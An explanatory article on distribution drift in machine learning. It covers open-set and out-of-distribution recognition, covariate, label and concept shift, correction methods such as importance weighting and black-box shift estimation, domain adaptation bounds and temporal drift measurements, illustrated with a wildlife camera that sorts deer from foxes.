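# Distribution drift, unseen classes and open vocabularies in AI systems

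## What does it mean for a learning system's inputs to be open?

Distribution drift and unseen classes are two ways that the data a machine-learning model is used on can differ from the data it learned from. Most practical classifiers (programs that sort pictures, messages or sensor readings into categories) are built by supervised learning. People collect examples and label each with the right category, and an algorithm then fits a function that reproduces those labels and, ideally, also works on new inputs. The method relies on future inputs resembling the collected ones and falling into the categories that the collectors thought of. The inputs are open when either condition fails.

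A classifier sorts pictures from a camera in a nature reserve into deer and fox. Its developers trained it on pictures from one summer. By January, the pictures show snow, thicker coats and longer nights. The rangers then move the camera to another reserve, where the undergrowth looks different and foxes far outnumber deer. Later, a badger walks past. The snow and the new reserve make it harder to tell deer from foxes, but one of the two labels is still correct, whereas neither is correct for the badger.

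*Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) discusses a very similar case, a forest-disease monitor fed by sensors. Its builders may train it on summer signals but want it to work in every season, and it may also encounter a disease carried by an insect new to the region. Zhou points out that simulating all such changes beforehand and training on the result works only for people who know, or can at least estimate, what will change and how.

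### Distributions, support and the closed-set assumption

The standard way to describe such cases is with a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of input x occurring together with label y. For the camera, x is a picture and y is the animal in it. The training pictures come from the source distribution, and the pictures the camera takes in use come from the target distribution. The joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and different factors can change. Snow changes the mix of pictures p(x) but not the correct label for each picture (covariate shift). A surplus of foxes changes the class frequencies p(y) (label shift). Sometimes the labelling rule p(y|x) changes, so that the same picture should get a different label (concept drift).

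Describing the badger case requires the support of a distribution, which is the region where data can occur. The label "badger" has probability zero in the source distribution but not in the target, so the target labels extend outside the support of the source labels. This is semantic shift. Inputs also have a support, and an input can fall outside it when its label does not, or the reverse. A picture of a deer in a snowstorm may be far from every training picture even though "deer" is a known label. A badger half hidden in grass at dusk may look so much like a fox that the picture falls well inside the familiar region, despite its new label. A rule that detects new labels only by how strange a picture looks will get both cases wrong.

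The closed-set assumption is that every input in use belongs to one of the classes fixed in advance. Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) define it this way in *Managing the unknown*. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same name for a stronger assumption, that test data are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Under their definition, the snow already breaks the assumption. The class-based definition is more useful because it separates two failures with different remedies. Better recognition of deer would fix the problem with snow, but getting better at telling deer from foxes would not help with the badger. If badgers make up a tenth of the pictures, a classifier that can only answer "deer" or "fox" will get at most 90% of the pictures right.

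An ordinary classifier gives the user no sign of this. A typical classifier computes a score for each known class and rescales the scores so that they sum to one. If the only known classes are deer and fox, they share all the probability, whatever the picture shows. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues note that models often assign inputs from unseen classes to a known one with high confidence. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates a related problem with a linear classifier that uses a plane to separate dogs from frogs and birds. The classifier labels everything on the dog side of the plane as a dog, including a raccoon, however far it lies from any dog in the training set.

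Letting the classifier abstain when its best score is low may not catch unseen classes. This "reject option" is much older than the work on unseen classes, and Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, warn against confusing the two. A classifier with a reject option still makes the closed-set assumption. It withholds an answer when the known classes are hard to tell apart, as with a blurred shape that could be a deer or a fox. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* makes the same objection, that "uncertain is not unknown". The badger may land nowhere near the boundary between known classes, so the classifier may not abstain.

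### Four kinds of class

Classes differ in how much developers know about them before deployment. Geng and colleagues sort them into four kinds, starting from Donald Rumsfeld's remark about known knowns. They took three kinds from earlier work and added the "unknown known" class. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) matches each kind to a learning problem. The table below lists these matches, with animals as illustrations.

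| Kind of class | What training offers | At the camera | Learning problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples | Deer, fox | Ordinary supervised learning |
| Known unknown | Examples that belong to none of the classes of interest | Hikers, farm dogs, empty frames | Learning with a background class |
| Unknown known | No examples, but a name or description | A badger, from its entry in a field guide | Zero-shot learning |
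| Unknown unknown | Nothing | An escaped zoo animal that nobody expected | Open-set learning |

A background class gives the classifier a third answer, "something else", with its own training pictures. In the formal definition by Costache and colleagues, the test inputs come from the same background classes as those pictures, so the definition doesn't cover animals unlike the ones they show.

Zero-shot learning uses descriptions to recognise classes that had no training examples. One function maps an image into a space of attributes or word vectors, and another maps points in that space to class names, so a system can get from "low, grey, striped face" to "badger" without having trained on pictures of badgers. The strict form of the problem tests only on unseen classes. Geng and colleagues consider this unrealistic because classes seen in training also keep appearing in use, so generalised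 zero-shot learning tests on both. Both forms require someone to list the new classes in advance, whereas open-set learning does not. For example, Costache and colleagues point out that no news topic classifier trained before December 2019 could have had a class for COVID-19.

Surveys define the two middle rows differently. Geng and colleagues define known unknown classes by labelled negatives, which are examples that someone has marked as outside the classes of interest, whether or not they form meaningful groups. Costache and colleagues define them as classes with training examples but no class labels. A folder of pictures that nobody has checked would arguably meet the second, looser definition but not the first.

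The disagreement over unknown known classes has larger consequences. Costache and colleagues require only that the developers know the class exists. Geng and colleagues also require side-information, such as a list of attributes. Suppose the rangers mention that badgers live in the reserve but supply neither a picture nor a description. The badger is then an unknown known class under Costache's definition and an unknown unknown class under Geng's. The two definitions agree on this case if the word "badger" itself counts as side-information, as it can for a model that has already learned from text what the word means. Zhou considers the setting still closed if people know the unseen class in advance.

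### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Several research fields deal with inputs that do not fit what a system has learned, and their names overlap. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies treat anomaly, novelty, outlier and out-of-distribution detection as synonyms, while others distinguish them. The tasks are easier to tell apart by what the learner receives and what it must return.

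In **open-set recognition**, the learner receives labelled examples of the known classes and must assign each test input to one of those classes or to "unknown". *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the possible answers as the known classes plus one extra symbol. The learner should give that symbol to both the badger and the escaped zoo animal, and does not have to tell them apart.

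**Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection** usually starts from the same labelled classes. The detector gives each input a score or flag for whether it comes from outside the training distribution, and it must not make the classification of familiar inputs less accurate. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that in classification this is the same problem as open-set recognition, but that researchers approach it differently. Open-set researchers tend to split one dataset by class. For example, they treat six of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST as known and the other four as unknown. OOD researchers more often treat a whole dataset as known, such as the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, and draw the outside inputs from another, such as the house numbers of SVHN. They may also train on a collection of outliers, which open-set researchers discourage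 because of the theoretical guarantees they seek.

Researchers differ on whether to call the snowy deer "OOD". Most work on OOD detection counts only new classes, on the grounds that a good classifier should be able to handle snow. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as medical images, where a cautious user may want the system to refuse any input that departs from the training conditions. They suggest flagging inputs to which a model cannot, or should not, generalise. This rule is sensible, but it makes the meaning of "out of distribution" depend on what the system is for.

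**Anomaly detection** treats both deer and foxes as "normal". The learner receives normal data, typically without class labels, and must return only "normal" or "anomalous". Yang and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, where an object's appearance changes but its kind does not, from semantic ones such as the badger. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the training set contains only normal samples, whereas Salehi and colleagues assume an unfiltered collection that may include a few anomalies, and reserve the term novelty detection for clean data. With either kind of training data, the learner does not report which animal passed. Geng and colleagues observe that treating the known classes as one discards the information that separates them and hurts performance on open-set problems.

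An **open-vocabulary** model must supply a name where an open-set recogniser would return "unknown". It learns from labelled examples of some base classes and from language tied to images, either as captions or through a vision-language model such as CLIP, which maps images and text into one vector space. At test time the user supplies a list of class names, called the query set, and the model must return one of them. If "badger" is on the list, the model can return it even if it had no labelled examples of badgers. The definition by Wu and colleagues does not allow "unknown" as an output.

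Zero-shot methods may not use any annotation of the unseen classes in training, whereas open-vocabulary methods may also learn from captions that name them. A model that has never seen a labelled badger may thus have learned from many captioned pictures of badgers, and "unseen" then means only that nobody supplied a label in the required form. The field's terminology can also mislead. *Vocabulary-informed Zero-shot and Open-set Learning* (2023) uses "open set recognition" for choosing a label from an entire vocabulary, which is much closer to the open-vocabulary task than to rejecting unknowns.

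**Open-world recognition** requires a system to learn new classes over time. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) defines it as a repeating cycle. The system starts with labelled known classes and must return, for each input, one of those classes or "unknown". People then label the collected unknowns, and the system must add the new classes to its classifier incrementally, ideally without retraining on everything. The badger might be "unknown" in May and a class of its own by July, once a ranger has labelled enough pictures, whereas an open-set recogniser would keep returning "unknown".

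### Where the terms came from

Tests of face recognition dealt with the open-set problem before it was formally defined. The person in front of the camera may not be in the database, so evaluators required a match to pass a threshold before the system accepted it. Scheirer and colleagues knew of no formal definition beyond such test protocols, and supplied one in 2013. Under their definition, the task is to find a recognition function that balances errors on the training data against open space risk, which is the risk of assigning a known class to inputs far from any known example.

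They also proposed a number for how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √( 2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes) )

where the target classes are those that the system must identify. Zero means a closed problem. Geng and colleagues found that the formula can misbehave: with 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 testing classes, it falls below zero. They replaced the target classes in the denominator with the training classes. For a camera trained on deer and fox and tested on deer, fox and badger, both versions give 1 − √(4/5), or about 11%. With ten species in the test the figure rises to 42%. The measure counts classes and nothing else, so a badger that passes once a year and one that passes every night make the problem equally open, as do a badger that resembles a fox and one that does not.

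Zhou's later term "open-environment" learning, from 2022, is broader. It covers four things that may change: the classes, the data distribution, the features that describe each input (for example, when a sensor's battery dies or someone installs a new sensor) and the learner's objective. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies the same four categories to models for tabular data.

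The meaning of "open world" has broadened further. In *Introduction to open-world AI*, Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) use it for sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance and to which the agent must adapt quickly and by itself, such as a chessboard gaining extra columns. They exclude the usual practice with self-driving cars, in which developers gather data from the fleet and retrain. Bendale and Boult's system needs a person to label its unknowns, so the term now covers both systems that rely on human help and systems that must adapt without it.

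All of these settings pose a problem for testing, because nobody can put a truly unknown class into a benchmark. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that the "unknown" classes in an evaluation are known ones that the researchers left out of training. Holder and colleagues add that the person who designs a system has often also chosen the novelties used to test it. SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023, therefore separated ten design teams from six evaluation teams and hid the novelties from the designers. This secrecy also made the results harder for peer reviewers to verify.

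## What kinds of drift are there when the classes stay the same?

Suppose the camera photographs only deer and foxes, never badgers. Every picture now has a correct label among the classifier's two, but the test score from the summer may still be a poor guide to January. The usual argument for trusting a test score rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average over a random sample is likely to be from the average over the distribution it was drawn from. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that the inequality does not hold when the sample comes from a different distribution than the one of interest. Developers then need a further assumption about what the source and target distributions share, and that assumption differs for each kind of drift.

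### What changes and what stays

Each kind of drift replaces one factor of p(x) p(y|x) or of p(y) p(x|y) and keeps the other:

covariate shift: p_target(x, y) = p_target(x) · p_source(y|x)

label shift: p_target(x, y) = p_target(y) · p_source(x|y)

concept drift: p_target(x, y) = p_source(x) · p_target(y|x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. Darkness changes the brightness and contrast of an image of a deer, but the correct label is still "deer". For label shift, *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients, because an outbreak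 has raised p(y), the proportion of patients with pneumonia, while infected lungs look the same on an X-ray as before. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of concept drift in which a language model trained before 2023 is asked which team Messi plays for. The correct answer to that question has since changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami.

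The formula for concept drift keeps p(x) fixed, as does the definition in *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025). Many authors require only that p(y|x) changes, so their definition overlaps with label shift. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), so p(y|x) usually changes when p(y) does. If the share of foxes rises, for example, a blurred shape that was equally likely to be a fox or a deer is now more likely to be a fox, even though neither animal's appearance has changed. Keeping p(x) fixed removes the overlap as long as foxes and deer look different, because a change in the share of foxes then changes p(x).

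Whether to assume covariate shift or label shift depends partly on the direction of causation, a connection that Lipton and colleagues take from earlier work by Schölkopf and others. If the inputs cause the label, p(y|x) describes the mechanism and is more likely to stay the same, which favours covariate shift. If the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, p(x|y) is more likely to stay the same, which favours label shift.

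Assuming label shift rather than covariate shift can change the answer a great deal. Lipton and colleagues mention a classifier whose only input is whether a patient coughs, and some invented rates show the effect. In August, 1% of patients have pneumonia. Of those, 90% cough, against 10% of everyone else, so 10.8% of all patients cough, and 8.3% of coughing patients have pneumonia. In January, 18% of patients cough. Under label shift, the coughing rates among patients with and without pneumonia stay the same, so the pneumonia rate must be 10% (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18), and half of the coughing patients have pneumonia. Under covariate shift, still only 8.3% of coughing patients have pneumonia, and the overall pneumonia rate is about 1.6%. January's unlabelled records fit both assumptions equally well.

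Real drift often satisfies neither assumption. Lipton and colleagues note that both fail whenever an unobserved variable affects inputs and labels together. In the reserve, the season is such a variable, because winter puts snow in the pictures and changes which animals are about. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) states that the kinds of drift rarely occur in isolation, and its datasets support this. One contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, labelled by sex. The two labels stay roughly balanced, so there is little label shift, but hairstyles and clothes change. Older models are less accurate on newer portraits, which is consistent with both covariate shift and concept drift. Another dataset, a collection of scientific abstracts, combines covariate shift with label shift because both the terminology and the mix of subjects change.

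### The dispute over terms

Some of the alternative names cause no confusion. Lipton and colleagues also call label shift "target shift", and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) also calls it "prior probability shift", but the formula is the same under each name. Yang, Han and colleagues treat "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms.

Other differences are substantive. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in p(y) while p(y|x) stays the same. But p(y) is the average of p(y|x) over p(x), so if p(y|x) stays fixed, p(y) can change only if p(x) does. Label shift under this definition is therefore a special case of covariate shift, and a correction that assumes a fixed p(x|y) is not justified.

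The terms "concept" and "semantic" cause the most confusion. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "concept/semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of dogs and cats, yet define it formally as any change in p(y|x). Messi's transfer and the badger would then share a name, although relabelling old inputs is enough to fix only the first. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for both label shift and concept shift. They also draw label shift as a new class appearing, next to the usual formula in which p(x|y) stays the same. The drawing is inconsistent with the formula, because a class with no source examples has no p_source(x|y) to preserve. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for new classes and keeps label shift separate, which is clearer. It attributes label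 shift mainly to curation, such as reweighting classes or mislabelling, which leaves out causes such as epidemics.

Researchers who study data streams use "concept drift" even more broadly. *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) defines a concept as the whole joint distribution at a given time, so all three kinds of change count as concept drift. Detecting concept drift without labels may therefore be possible under one definition but impossible under another.

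### Covariate shift and importance weighting

If only p(x) has changed, the labelled source examples still carry the right labels and merely occur in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss of a classifier f on one example, say 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Summing over all pictures and labels,

target error = Σ p_target(x) p_target(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y).

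Under covariate shift, p_source(y|x) can replace p_target(y|x). Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) then gives

target error = Σ p_source(x) p_source(y|x) · w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y), where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x).

This is an average over the source distribution, with each example weighted by w(x). Developers can therefore use source labels to estimate the target error or to train a classifier to minimise it. Lipton and colleagues credit Shimodaira (2000) with proposing these weights for training.

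Suppose that 10% of the camera's training pictures were taken at night, against 60% of the pictures in use, and that the classifier gets 2% of day pictures and 20% of night pictures wrong. Its error on the source data is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8%. Weighting each night picture by 0.6/0.1 = 6 and each day picture by 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 gives an error of 12.8%, which equals the error in use (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.20).

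The derivation divides by p_source(x), so p_source(x) must be above zero wherever p_target(x) is. The camera's training pictures all came from one summer and contain no snow. If half of January's pictures contain snow, no weighting of the training examples can represent them. The weighted sum covers only the snowless half of the target and omits the classifier's errors on snow. More data from the same summer would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

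Slight overlap between the training and deployment data also causes problems. If one training picture in a thousand shows snow, each such picture has a weight of 500. In a training set of 2,000, two pictures carry half of the total weight, and the result depends on which two they happen to be. Lipton and colleagues warn of this high variance and suggest that developers may prefer an unweighted classifier, with its known bias. The weights are also hard to obtain, because estimating density ratios for high-dimensional inputs such as pictures often relies on kernel methods, which scale poorly with dataset size.

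Non-overlapping supports also undermine the definition of covariate shift. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that a conditional probability such as p_source(y|x) is arbitrary at inputs outside the source's support. The summer data don't determine the labels of snowy pictures, so no one can use those data to check whether the labelling rule has stayed the same. People accept that it has for snow because they already know that a deer in snow is still a deer. They may not have such knowledge about a new family of enzymes, for example.

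### Label shift and black-box shift estimation

Label shift allows a correction that never compares pictures with pictures. Lipton and colleagues call it black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the outputs of an existing classifier. It estimates the class frequencies in use from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, under three conditions:

- p(x|y) is the same in source and target.
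- Every class that occurs in use also occurs in training.
- The classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it gives each answer to each true class, is invertible.

The classifier's answer depends only on the picture. If deer look the same as before, the classifier calls the same share of them "deer" as before, and likewise for foxes. Each answer's overall frequency in use is therefore a mixture of known rates, in unknown proportions:

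p_target(answer) = Σ p_source(answer|y) · p_target(y), summed over the classes y.

Suppose that on held-out source pictures the classifier calls 90% of deer "deer" and 20% of foxes "deer", and that half of the training pictures showed deer. In use, it calls 34% of pictures "deer". With p for the true share of deer,

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34, so 0.7p = 0.14 and p = 0.20.

Of the animals, 20% are deer. Counting the classifier's deer labels would have given 34%, because there are so many foxes that the classifier mislabels many of them as deer. With more classes, there is one such equation for each class, and inverting the confusion matrix solves them together.

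The estimate also changes the reading of single pictures. Deer have gone from 50% to 20%, a weight of 0.4, and foxes from 50% to 80%, a weight of 1.6. Since p(x|y) has not changed, Bayes' rule lets the user multiply each class's old probability by its weight and rescale. For a picture scored 0.70 deer and 0.30 fox,

(0.70 × 0.4) / (0.70 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 1.6) = 0.28 / 0.76 ≈ 0.37.

The best answer is now "fox". This step requires the score of 0.70 to be a true source probability. The estimate of 20% doesn't depend on that, because black-box shift estimation works with biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated classifiers. Lipton and colleagues instead make the correction by retraining the classifier with each example weighted by its class.

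A poor classifier does cost precision. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the 34% moves the estimate by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 points. If the classifier called 60% of deer and 50% of foxes "deer", the same error would move it by 10 points, and with equal rates the equation would have no unique solution. The general error bound has the same form. With n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples, k classes, a constant C and w for the list of class weights,

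squared error of the weights ≤ (C/σ²) · (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m),

where σ, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, approaches zero as classes become indistinguishable. The ‖w‖² term grows when a class is much commoner in use than in training. Lipton and colleagues conclude that developers who know nothing about the future class frequencies should build a training set with equal classes.

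Noise can produce impossible estimates. If the camera labeled only 15% of a small batch "deer", the equation would give p = −7%. The algorithm sets negative weights to zero because they would reward mistakes on that class during retraining. A noisy correction can also make the classifier worse when nothing has shifted. Lipton and colleagues propose correcting only after a test has found a shift.

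Their experiments used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. On MNIST, their estimates appeared to improve faster with more data than those of kernel mean matching, a rival method that they could run on at most about 8,000 examples. They created the shifts by resampling the classes, which guarantees that p(x|y) stays the same. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the method works when this assumption holds, but they do not show how often the assumption holds in real data.

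The estimate can be far off when label shift doesn't hold. In the two-species example, suppose that deer still make up 20% of the animals, but snow leads the classifier to call 40% of foxes "deer" instead of 20%. It then calls 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 50% of pictures "deer", and the equation gives 43% deer, more than twice the true share. Lipton and colleagues propose a two-sample test as a partial check, since under label shift the training pictures, once weighted by class, should match the new pictures statistically. A picture of a badger violates the condition that every class occurs in training, and label shift with an added class needs its own assumptions.

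### Why unlabelled inputs cannot reveal concept drift

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because it changes p(y|x), the distribution a supervised model tries to estimate. It is also the hardest to notice. In pure concept drift p(x) stays the same, so unlabelled inputs from before and after the change have the same distribution, and no algorithm can tell them apart better than by guessing, however many it receives.

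Suppose people ask a language model exactly the same questions about football in 2024 as they did in 2022, but a player has changed clubs in between. Nobody could detect the transfer from the questions alone, or from the model's answers, because a fixed model gives the same answers to the same questions, and its confidence stays high. To detect the change, someone has to supply a correct answer from 2024.

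In practice the inputs often change along with the rule, for example when users begin to mention Miami. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes "real" drift, where only p(y|x) changes, from "virtual" drift in the inputs and from mixtures of the two. It finds that only virtual drift and mixtures can be detected without labels. Even then, the detector responds to the change in the inputs, so it would fire when Miami became a popular topic whether or not Messi had moved there.

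### A bound on the error in use

A result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, covers all these cases at once, including changes that fit none of the three formulas. It concerns classifiers with two labels, chosen from some fixed family, such as all linear rules. For every classifier h in the family, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the unlabelled samples,

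target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d̂ + 4 √( (2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m ) + λ.

**The source error** is the share of source inputs that h gets wrong, which developers can estimate from labelled data.

**The divergence d̂** measures how much the two sets of inputs differ in ways this family of classifiers can detect. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs. The largest gap between those two fractions, over all pairs, is ½ d̂. If some pair disagrees on 4% of summer pictures and 24% of winter pictures, and no pair has a larger gap, then ½ d̂ is 0.20. Computing d̂ requires no labels.

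**The square-root term** accounts for the error in estimating the divergence from m unlabelled inputs on each side. Here v is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear rules on nine measurements, v is 10. With 10,000 inputs per side and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.57, which makes the bound useless because random guessing has an error rate of only 0.5. With a million inputs per side, the term falls to about 0.07.

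**The joint error λ** is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Let g be the classifier whose source and target errors sum to λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the rate at which h and g disagree on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. Their disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of g. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

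If λ is small, some classifier in the family has low error on both source and target, and a low source error with a small divergence implies a low target error. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, so training on source labels alone cannot be expected to find a good one for the target. Computing λ requires target labels because it includes a target error.

Concept drift appears in this term. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then given to a new user. Suppose the new user receives the same kinds of mail but disagrees with the others about whether 30% of it is spam. The divergence is zero, but λ is at least 0.30 because any single filter is wrong about each disputed message for one side or the other. A filter that is perfect for the existing users would misclassify 30% of the new user's mail, and its developers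 could not detect this without asking the new user, because the source error and divergence would both be zero.

The bound does not divide by p_source(x), so it still holds when the source and target supports do not overlap, where importance weighting breaks down. To rely on it for the snowy pictures, developers must assume that λ is small. A richer family of classifiers can reduce λ, but it also contains more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, which can raise both the divergence and the VC dimension. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) compares linear and nonlinear support vector machines and finds very different divergences for the same pair of datasets.

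Even the divergence is hard to measure. *Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning* (2019) notes that Ben-David and colleagues used a simpler quantity in their experiments. It is found by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The domains differ if the classifier succeeds, but chance-level performance shows only that the classifier family cannot distinguish them. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most families, so in practice this quantity is also approximated.

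Having a few target labels reduces the dependence on λ. If training gives weight α to the error on labelled target examples and 1 − α to the source error, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), where d is the true divergence. As α grows, the differences between the domains matter less, but training relies more on the few labelled target examples.

Later work has tried to replace λ. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) calls λ usually intractable and often very conservative, and uses the average distance between the source and target labelling functions instead. This makes concept drift an explicit term in the bound, but Chen and Xia object that the distance is undefined where the supports do not overlap. They instead match source inputs to nearby target inputs by optimal transport, a method that turns one distribution into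 another with the least total movement. The average distance between matched inputs measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their labels measures concept shift. Their bound adds both to the source error, each multiplied by a constant that reflects how sharply the classifier's output or the loss can change.

Chen and Xia tested this on a competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes, in which thousands of participants had struggled with enzyme families absent from the training data. They trained on 60 families and estimated a bound for each of the other 120. Most of the bounds were slightly above the measured errors, and concept shift accounted for much of the failure. On PACS, a benchmark of objects in different visual styles, the bounds were looser but still followed the trend of the errors. Measuring the concept term requires labelled examples from the target,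 so a team with only unlabelled inputs cannot compute the bound.

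## How much accuracy is lost when time passes or the place changes?

A team that has the labelled target examples needed for Chen and Xia's bound can also measure the error directly. Researchers do this with old, already labelled data by training a model on the earlier years, or on some of the places, and testing it on the rest. The drop in accuracy they measure reflects the combined effect of every kind of drift in the data.

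### The temporal drift matrix

Training before a date and testing after it gives a single score that depends on the date chosen, so Holzinger and Colletti vary the date. They divide a dataset into consecutive periods and reserve 30% of each for testing, so that even scores on periods a model was trained on come from examples it has not seen. For each period, they train a model on the remaining data from that period and all earlier ones, then test it on every period. The scores form a temporal drift matrix, where M_ij is the score on period j of the model trained on data through period i.

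For the camera in the reserve, a small matrix with invented accuracies might look like this:

| Trained up to | Tested on 2023 | Tested on 2024 | Tested on 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| 2024 | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| 2025 | 89% | 92% | 94% |

The diagonal shows each model's score on the last period it trained on. The average of these scores, 92%, is the in-distribution score. The cells to the right of the diagonal show each model's score on years after its training ended, and their average, 82%, is the future score. Holzinger and Colletti call the 10-point difference the decay.

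The decay reflects differences between the models as well as drift, because the two averages weight the models differently. The 2023 model supplies one of the three diagonal cells but two of the three future cells. In a matrix with 104 yearly periods, models trained on the first half of the years supply about three quarters of the future cells, and those models have the least training data. Even with no drift, the decay would be positive if models trained on more years were more accurate.

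### A century of portraits

The longest test uses the American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, labelled by sex. Holzinger and Colletti trained four families of networks on them, each in three sizes. A multilayer perceptron treats the image as a list of pixel values, with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it can detect a local pattern anywhere in it. A residual network adds shortcut connections that make deeper versions easier to train. A vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. Holzinger and Colletti also tested nine encoders, including CLIP, that had been pretrained on large image collections. They froze these and trained only a final linear layer on the portraits.

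The two larger convolutional networks score nearly 93% on data from their own period and about 79% on data from later years. The smallest perceptron loses only 7.1 points, but it starts lower, at about 69%, and falls to 62%. The frozen encoders lose between 7.9 and 10.4 points and end between 58% and 71%.

Holzinger and Colletti attribute the pattern to what each network extracts. In their account, a convolutional network learns the local details that best separate male from female portraits in the training years, and those details become unreliable as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. Their evidence is saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a model's output. In the maps for training up to 1970, the large convolutional network relies mainly on two compact spots at the eyes, while the perceptron uses the whole frame, including the background. The maps show that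 the convolutional network depends on a small region, but not that this region changed over the decades, and the researchers call their analysis descriptive rather than mechanistic.

Counting points lost also favours weak models. Guessing scores 50% here, so a model at 69% has only 19 points to lose. The smallest perceptron loses 37% of its margin over guessing, and DINOv3-S, the encoder with the smallest decay, loses half. The largest convolutional network loses 32%, which makes it the steadiest of the three by this measure.

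The choice of training cutoff matters as much as the choice of network. The table shows average accuracy for each family at two cutoffs.

| Family | Trained up to 1944, tested on 1944 | Same models, later years | Trained up to 1978, tested on 1978 | Same models, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 97.0% | 80.3% | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Residual | 98.2% | 82.0% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Perceptron | 82.4% | 70.0% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
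| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 70.7% | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| Frozen encoders | 88.6% | 67.2% | 66.2% | 70.6% |

With the 1944 cutoff, the frozen encoders lose 21 points and the convolutional networks 17, the reverse of their order in the overall averages. With the 1978 cutoff, every model family does better on later years than on 1978. Portraits from the late 1970s seem to be unusually hard, and accuracy recovers once fashions change, so it does not fall steadily as the gap in years grows.

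Averaged over all cutoffs, accuracy appears to decline towards chance as the gap between training and testing grows. Part of that decline comes from which models are included in the average at each gap. Only models trained on the earliest years can be tested across a gap of 90 years, and the models trained on 1905 alone score between 40% and 70% even on other portraits from 1905.

Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that size and architecture are partly confounded, because the families differ in capacity and the smallest perceptron, convolutional and residual networks decay less than their larger versions. They averaged results over five training runs per model but ran no significance tests, so small differences in rank are weak evidence of a real difference between models.

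### Product reviews and scientific abstracts

The same study applied the matrix to text. One task was to predict the star rating of an Amazon review written between 2014 and 2023. Performance is measured by squared error, averaged so that each of the five ratings counts equally. The error of a small recurrent network, which reads the review word by word, rises from 0.68 on reviews from its training period to 0.80 on later ones. The smallest feed-forward network, which averages the words and ignores their order, has a smaller rise, from 0.77 to 0.84, but its error is higher in both periods.

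When training stops after the first half of 2014, it still beats the medium-sized feed-forward network on reviews from the training period (0.79 to 0.89) but does worse on later reviews (1.07 to 0.99). In this case, a developer who chose by the score at training time would have picked the worse model for later use.

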